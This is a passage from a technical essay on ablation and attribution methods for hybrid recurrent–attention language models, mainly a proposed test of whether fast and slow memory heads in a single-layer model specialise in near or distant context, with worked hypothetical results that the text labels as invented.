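contribution = lead of a over b before the swap − lead of a over b after the swap

where the lead is the difference between the two digits' logits. A layer that supplies the digit has a large contribution, because the swap makes it supply the wrong one.

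When training included equal numbers of short and long gaps, the recurrent layers came to do most of the retrieval, even across 8,192 spaces. This contradicts the usual claim that hybrids rely on attention for distant information. Attention did more of the retrieval when a larger share of the training examples had long gaps. Shen and colleagues attribute the recurrent layers' early lead to their initial decay factors, which favour short distances, and argue that ordinary text has more short-range patterns than long-range ones.

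They then froze the weights of the recurrent layers at various points in training, so these layers still worked but could no longer learn. The attention layers' contribution immediately rose sharply, and the training signal reaching them grew to about ten times its usual size. When the recurrent layers resumed learning, the attention layers kept this larger contribution if the freeze had begun before step 125, but lost some of it if the freeze had begun later.

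Freezing gives better evidence of competition than removal would, because it does not damage the network. The experimenters' explanation is that once one type of layer can retrieve the digits, few errors remain for the other type to learn from.

The swap identifies the layer that delivers the digit at the answer position, which may not be the layer that carried it across the gap. An attention layer could have moved the digit to a nearby position, where a recurrent layer then picked it up. Shen and colleagues could check for this by limiting how far back each layer can reach.

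They also applied the idea to language models of up to a billion parameters, freezing the recurrent layers early in training so that the attention layers could start learning first. They report lower loss and better retrieval at a range of context lengths. This suggests that ordinary training does not always divide the work between the two kinds of layer in the most useful way. A removal experiment on a finished hybrid can therefore show which layers retrieve distant information in that model, but not whether other layers could have learned to do so.

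### Removing a part after training and training without it

Borobia and colleagues warn that removing a component from a trained model is not equivalent to training a model without it. Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying results show how large the difference can be. With every decay factor fixed to 1, the update rule of gated linear attention becomes that of plain linear attention, and the rule of Kimi Delta Attention becomes that of DeltaNet. The same change therefore appears in both forms:

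| Design with decay in every channel | Trained with decay | Decay removed after training | Trained without decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 66.8% | 58.4% | 91.4% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 48.5% | 0.4% | 90.4% |

Models that never had decay copied far more accurately than models trained with it, so the copying task does not require decay. But networks trained with decay depend on it, and removing it after training harms their performance, especially in Kimi Delta Attention.

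Removing attention raised the average loss by 1.15 nats in Falcon-H1 and by 4.41 nats in Qwen3.5. But Lindqvist and Orvieto's recurrent language models, which were trained without attention, came within 0.04 nats of a comparable transformer's loss on about 98% of tokens. The other 2% completed rare word pairs that had already appeared in the text, and on those tokens the recurrent models' losses were 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than the transformer's.

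The models differ in size and training, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the harm from removing attention comes from taking away input that later layers were trained to use. Only a small part of the harm may come from losing information that recurrent layers could not have been trained to provide.

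## A worked test of fast and slow memory heads

*A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (Zanmin Wang, May 2026) describes a recurrent network with only 15 memory heads, all in one layer. With so few heads, an experimenter can test removing every possible group of six.

The model has 130 million parameters and carries a single vector of 2,496 numbers, called the state, from token to token. At each step it adds the new token to the state, then the output of a small feed-forward network and whatever the memory heads retrieve. Each head stores key–value pairs in a 128 × 256 matrix and erases as it writes, like Gated DeltaNet. The model's perplexity on held-out web text is 18.06, against 16.05 for a 12-layer transformer of the same size. A version that Wang trained without memory heads reached 23.51, a loss 0.26 nats higher than the full model's. The memory heads are therefore useful as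 a group, but this comparison can't show which ones matter.

All 15 heads have the same design. On held-out text, six had "half-lives" of 1 to 3 tokens and nine had values of 5 to 322. Wang measured these as the time until the decay product falls to 1/e, rather than to one half. With constant decay, the slowest head's true half-life would be about 223 tokens, and it would keep only 4.5% of an input after 1,000 tokens, so "long-range" here means a few hundred tokens.

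The gap between 3 and 5 tokens is so narrow that a different sample of text could move a head across it. *DASC* (2026), which proposes a way to compress recurrent memories, found that retention estimated from the weights of three larger models correlated well with retention on real text (0.80 to 0.90). It adds that ranking heads in a similar order doesn't guarantee that the two measures agree at a fixed cutoff. The experimenter should therefore use one set of documents to assign the heads to the two groups and another to run the test.

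Wang trained one model per design and has not tested whether this one uses its slow heads for long-range prediction.

### Similarity that comes from a shared mean

Wang also compared the state at one token with the state k tokens later. Their cosine similarity levelled off near 0.65 and stayed there out to 1,500 tokens. This plateau comes from a constant vector present in every state, so it is not evidence of a very long memory.

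The states have a typical length of 132, and their mean has a length of 107. If each state is the mean plus a part unrelated to the corresponding part of a distant state, the expected similarity is about

107² / 132² = 0.66

at any distance. (The paper gives the mean's length as 58% of a typical state's, but 107/132 is 81%, which is the figure that fits the plateau.) Passing the mean through the model's output layer gives high probabilities to common tokens such as the comma, "and" and "the". It therefore seems to encode a default guess, whatever the text.

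After Wang subtracted each sequence's mean, the similarity fell from 0.31 at a distance of one token to about 0 by 256 tokens. This correction may remove too much. If the state carries a document's topic throughout, the topic is part of that document's mean and is subtracted too. Subtracting a single mean calculated from many documents would keep the topic.

Some heads may contribute a steady amount to the shared mean, which is another reason to replace a head's output with its average instead of zero.

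### Comparing the heads with their untrained versions

Because nothing in the design divides the heads, Wang concludes that the split emerges from training. But heads with the same design can start with different decay rates. If we ignore the input's contribution, the usual random starting values for Gated DeltaNet, which *ArchSpace* (2026) also uses, would give about 11 of 15 untrained heads retention times above 5 tokens and two or three heads retention times of 3 tokens or less. The chance of at least one head above 322 tokens would be nearly even. Much the same spread could therefore exist before any training.

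Wang's formula for the decay includes only one of Gated DeltaNet's two random factors. That factor usually starts between 0.01 and 16, but the paper does not give its starting value. If it is initialised in the usual way, about 98% of heads would start with a memory shorter than 5 tokens, and the slow pool would have to come from training. Running the published code at its starting weights would show whether the slow pool is already there before training.

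In *On the Importance of Gating*, Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) trained seven Mamba models, each with a different starting decay strength, on a task involving logical rules. After 200,000 steps, the median retention time had gone from 297 tokens to 315 in one model, from 17 to 14 in another and from 2.8 to 3.0 in a third. The order of the seven models by median retention time stayed the same, although medians can hide changes in individual heads.

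Heads that can learn different timescales do not always split into a fast group and a slow group. In *SymbolicLight V1* (2026), each head learns its own decay, but the decays within a layer stayed similar. In the first layer, all 48 heads from four training runs had half-lives between 7.1 and 8.5 tokens.

The comparison with the untrained model does not affect the removal experiments, because the trained model may rely on differences that existed before training.

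### Sorting the tokens

Splitting tokens into just two groups, near-dependent and far-dependent, would work badly here. If a token depends on a word 30 tokens back, that word is out of reach for every fast head and also for the slow heads with the shortest memory.

It is better to use two cuts and leave out the tokens in between:

- **Near-dependent:** the loss with the last 8 tokens is within 0.1 nats of the full-text loss, but the loss with the last 2 tokens is more than 2 nats higher.
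- **Far-dependent:** the loss with only the last 64 tokens is more than 2 nats higher than with the full text.

Both groups also need a full-text loss below 2 nats. At a distance of 64 tokens, the slowest head still holds 82% of an input, while the fast heads hold practically nothing of their own. The state might still carry some information that far without the memory, so the experimenter should repeat the test with a cut at 256 tokens, where the slowest head still holds 45% of an input.

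Wang's 12-layer transformer can do the sorting because it uses the same vocabulary and training text, and it does not need a separate run for every token. Lindqvist and Orvieto get short-context losses from one extra pass. They divide the text into windows of up to 512 tokens, restart the model at each boundary, and use only tokens at least 128 positions into a window. For the 64-token cut, one could use windows of 128 tokens and keep only the second half of each. A second pass with the boundaries moved by 64 tokens would cover the rest.

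Far-dependent tokens will be scarce. Lindqvist and Orvieto examined about 16 million tokens from the same collection of web text, using the same tokenizer, and found that 0.29% completed a rare pair of tokens last seen at least 512 tokens back. Their definition differs from the one here, but that rate suggests that a million tokens of test text would contain a few thousand useful cases.

The experimenter must also check that the single-layer model benefits from distant text when predicting the selected tokens, because it may benefit less than the transformer does. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the single-layer model scored 14.6% and the transformer scored 22.3%.

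### Removing six heads at a time

For a fair comparison with the removal of six fast heads, the experimenter should remove six slow heads at a time, rather than all nine, and average the results over all 84 possible sets. Each slow head appears in 56 of these sets, so all nine count equally.

For each removal, the experimenter uses mean ablation, then repeats the test with resampling. The experimenter should insert the replacement values after the model has normalised and gated what the heads retrieve, because normalisation could otherwise rescale them.

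The experimenter should also record how far each removal moves the state, because retention time is a poor guide to this. In the three models that *DASC* examined, retention estimated from the weights correlated only 0.44 to 0.63 with the size of the stored memory.

Information can be relayed between heads even in a single layer. A slow head can retrieve a name, and the state can then carry it for several tokens, during which a fast head may store it again. Removing the heads at every token therefore measures everything that depends on them, including what they added to the state earlier, while removing them only at the step that predicts the test token measures what they contribute at that step. If the first removal does much more harm than the second, the model is probably using information that the heads retrieved earlier.

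### Capping the slow heads' retention

The last step tests whether the slow heads matter because of what they retain. Their retention times alone cannot show this, partly because the model normalises what the heads retrieve, which can scale an old item back up after decay has shrunk it.

Some designs limit this effect. *Dynamical Kernel Attention* (Racioppo, 2026) adds a constant to the sum that normalises each attention head's output, so a head with weak evidence makes only a small update. Each head's decay rate then sets a window, and dropping tokens beyond that window can change the head's output only by a bounded amount. Wang's heads lack this guarantee, so the experimenter has to limit their memory directly.

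Capping every slow head's retention time at 14 tokens leaves at most 1% of an input after 64 tokens, but it also weakens recent inputs, leaving at most 56% after 8 tokens. A more precise method saves the keys, values and gates from an intact run, starts with an empty memory 64 tokens before the test token, and repeats the writes from there. This excludes everything the heads stored earlier and reproduces the later writes exactly, including what they erase.

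A cap can also help the model by removing irrelevant stored items. In the simplified recurrent model that Tong and colleagues analyse, the variance from these items grows in proportion to the retention time. The measured change is therefore the harm from losing useful old information minus any benefit from removing irrelevant information.

### Three invented sets of results

All the results in this table are invented. They show increases in loss, in nats. The figures for slow heads are averages over the 84 sets.

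| | Slow removed: far | Slow removed: near | Fast removed: far | Fast removed: near | Slow capped: far | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Case 2 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Case 3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.57 |

### Case 1: the effects cross

The contrast is (0.30 − 0.05) − (0.08 − 0.40) = 0.57. The effects also cross, because removing slow heads harms far-dependent tokens more than removing fast heads does (0.30 against 0.08), while removing fast heads does more harm to near-dependent tokens (0.40 against 0.05). Capping the slow heads' retention causes most of the harm to far-dependent tokens that removing those heads causes, so the slow heads' effect depends largely on old information.

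To find out whether the fast heads are unusual, the experimenter can compare them with every other set of six. There are 5,005 ways to choose six heads from 15, so testing every set on the same million tokens of text would mean processing about 5 billion tokens, with no retraining.

The experimenter ranks the fast set twice, once by how much harm its removal does to near-dependent tokens and once by how little harm it does to far-dependent tokens. The p-value for each ranking is the set's rank divided by 5,005. If the fast set comes first in both, each p-value is 1/5,005, or about 0.0002. If it comes first in one and 400th in the other, the p-values are about 0.0002 and 0.08. A claim that the effects cross needs both rankings to be significant, so the test uses the larger p-value.

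This p-value addresses only the possibility that six heads chosen from these 15 without regard to retention time would do as well. It does not show that there are two kinds of head, because the fast set could also rank first if the heads' importance changed gradually with retention time.

Nor does the p-value cover new documents, which need an interval from resampled documents, or other training runs of the same design.

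The average over the 84 slow sets also doesn't show whether the effect depends on a single head. Suppose removing any of the 56 sets that contain the slowest head raises the loss on far-dependent tokens by 0.45 nats, and removing any of the other 28 doesn't change it. The average increase is still 0.30 nats, even though the effect depends on the slowest head. The ranking on far-dependent tokens would probably reveal this, because 3,003 of the 5,005 sets leave out that head, and removing many of them would raise the loss as little as removing the fast set does. An author should therefore report the range over the 84 sets as well as their average.

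If the effect is spread across the slow heads and the intervals over documents exclude zero, the author can defend this sentence:

In this trained model, the slow heads matter more than the fast heads for predicting tokens that depend on text from more than 64 tokens back, mostly because of information the slow heads stored that long ago. The fast heads matter more for predicting tokens that depend only on the last eight tokens.

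### Case 2: the slow heads matter more for everything

Removing the slow heads does almost as much harm to near-dependent tokens as to far-dependent ones, so the contrast is only (0.30 − 0.28) − (0.10 − 0.09) = 0.01. An experimenter who tested only far-dependent tokens would miss this. They would get the same 0.30 for the slow heads as in case 1, and might conclude that these heads specialise in distant text.

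The two rankings also distinguish this case from case 1. The fast set may rank first for doing little harm to far-dependent tokens, but it will rank near the bottom for harm to near-dependent ones, so the larger of its two p-values will be close to 1.

Capping retention still raises loss by 0.20 nats on far-dependent tokens, so the slow heads supply distant information. But they contribute about as much to predictions that don't need it, which shows that a head can supply distant information without specialising in it.

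Slow heads might also matter more because their outputs are larger. The experimenter can check this by changing those outputs just enough to move the state as far as removing the fast heads does. If the rises fall to about 0.10 and 0.09, output size could explain the whole difference between the groups.

Suppose the 95% interval for the contrast runs from −0.03 to 0.05, and the experimenter decided in advance that a contrast below 0.10 would be too small to matter. The result then rules out a specialisation of that size, subject to the usual doubt about self-repair. The author could write:

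In this trained model, removing slow heads harms prediction more than removing fast heads does. However, we found no meaningful difference between slow and fast heads in how that harm is split between tokens that need distant text and tokens that need only recent text.

### Case 3: long memory does not explain the effect

The removal results match case 1, including the contrast of 0.57 and the crossed effects. But capping the slow heads' retention raises the loss on far-dependent tokens by only 0.03 nats, a tenth of the rise from removing them. Most of the slow heads' contribution to these tokens must therefore come from something other than information they themselves stored long ago.

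The slow heads may relay distant information that the state has carried forward. Alternatively, the far-dependent group may contain many names, which the slow heads handle at any distance. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter can replace the slow heads' outputs with their averages over runs in which only the distant text differs. If this raises the loss by nearly 0.30 nats, the heads pass on distant information that reached them through more recent steps. If the loss barely changes, their contribution does not depend on the distant text. Comparing names last used 10 tokens ago with names last used 200 tokens ago would then test the second explanation.

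The cap's small effect could also be the sum of two larger, opposing effects. Losing old information might raise the loss by 0.10 nats while having less clutter lowers it by 0.07. A lower loss on near-dependent tokens under the cap would suggest this, since old information does little to help predict them.

Without these further tests, the author can still report the crossed effects, but not attribute them to long memory:

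In this trained model, tokens that need distant text depend more on the slow heads than on the fast heads, but limiting how long the slow heads retain information has little effect on those tokens.
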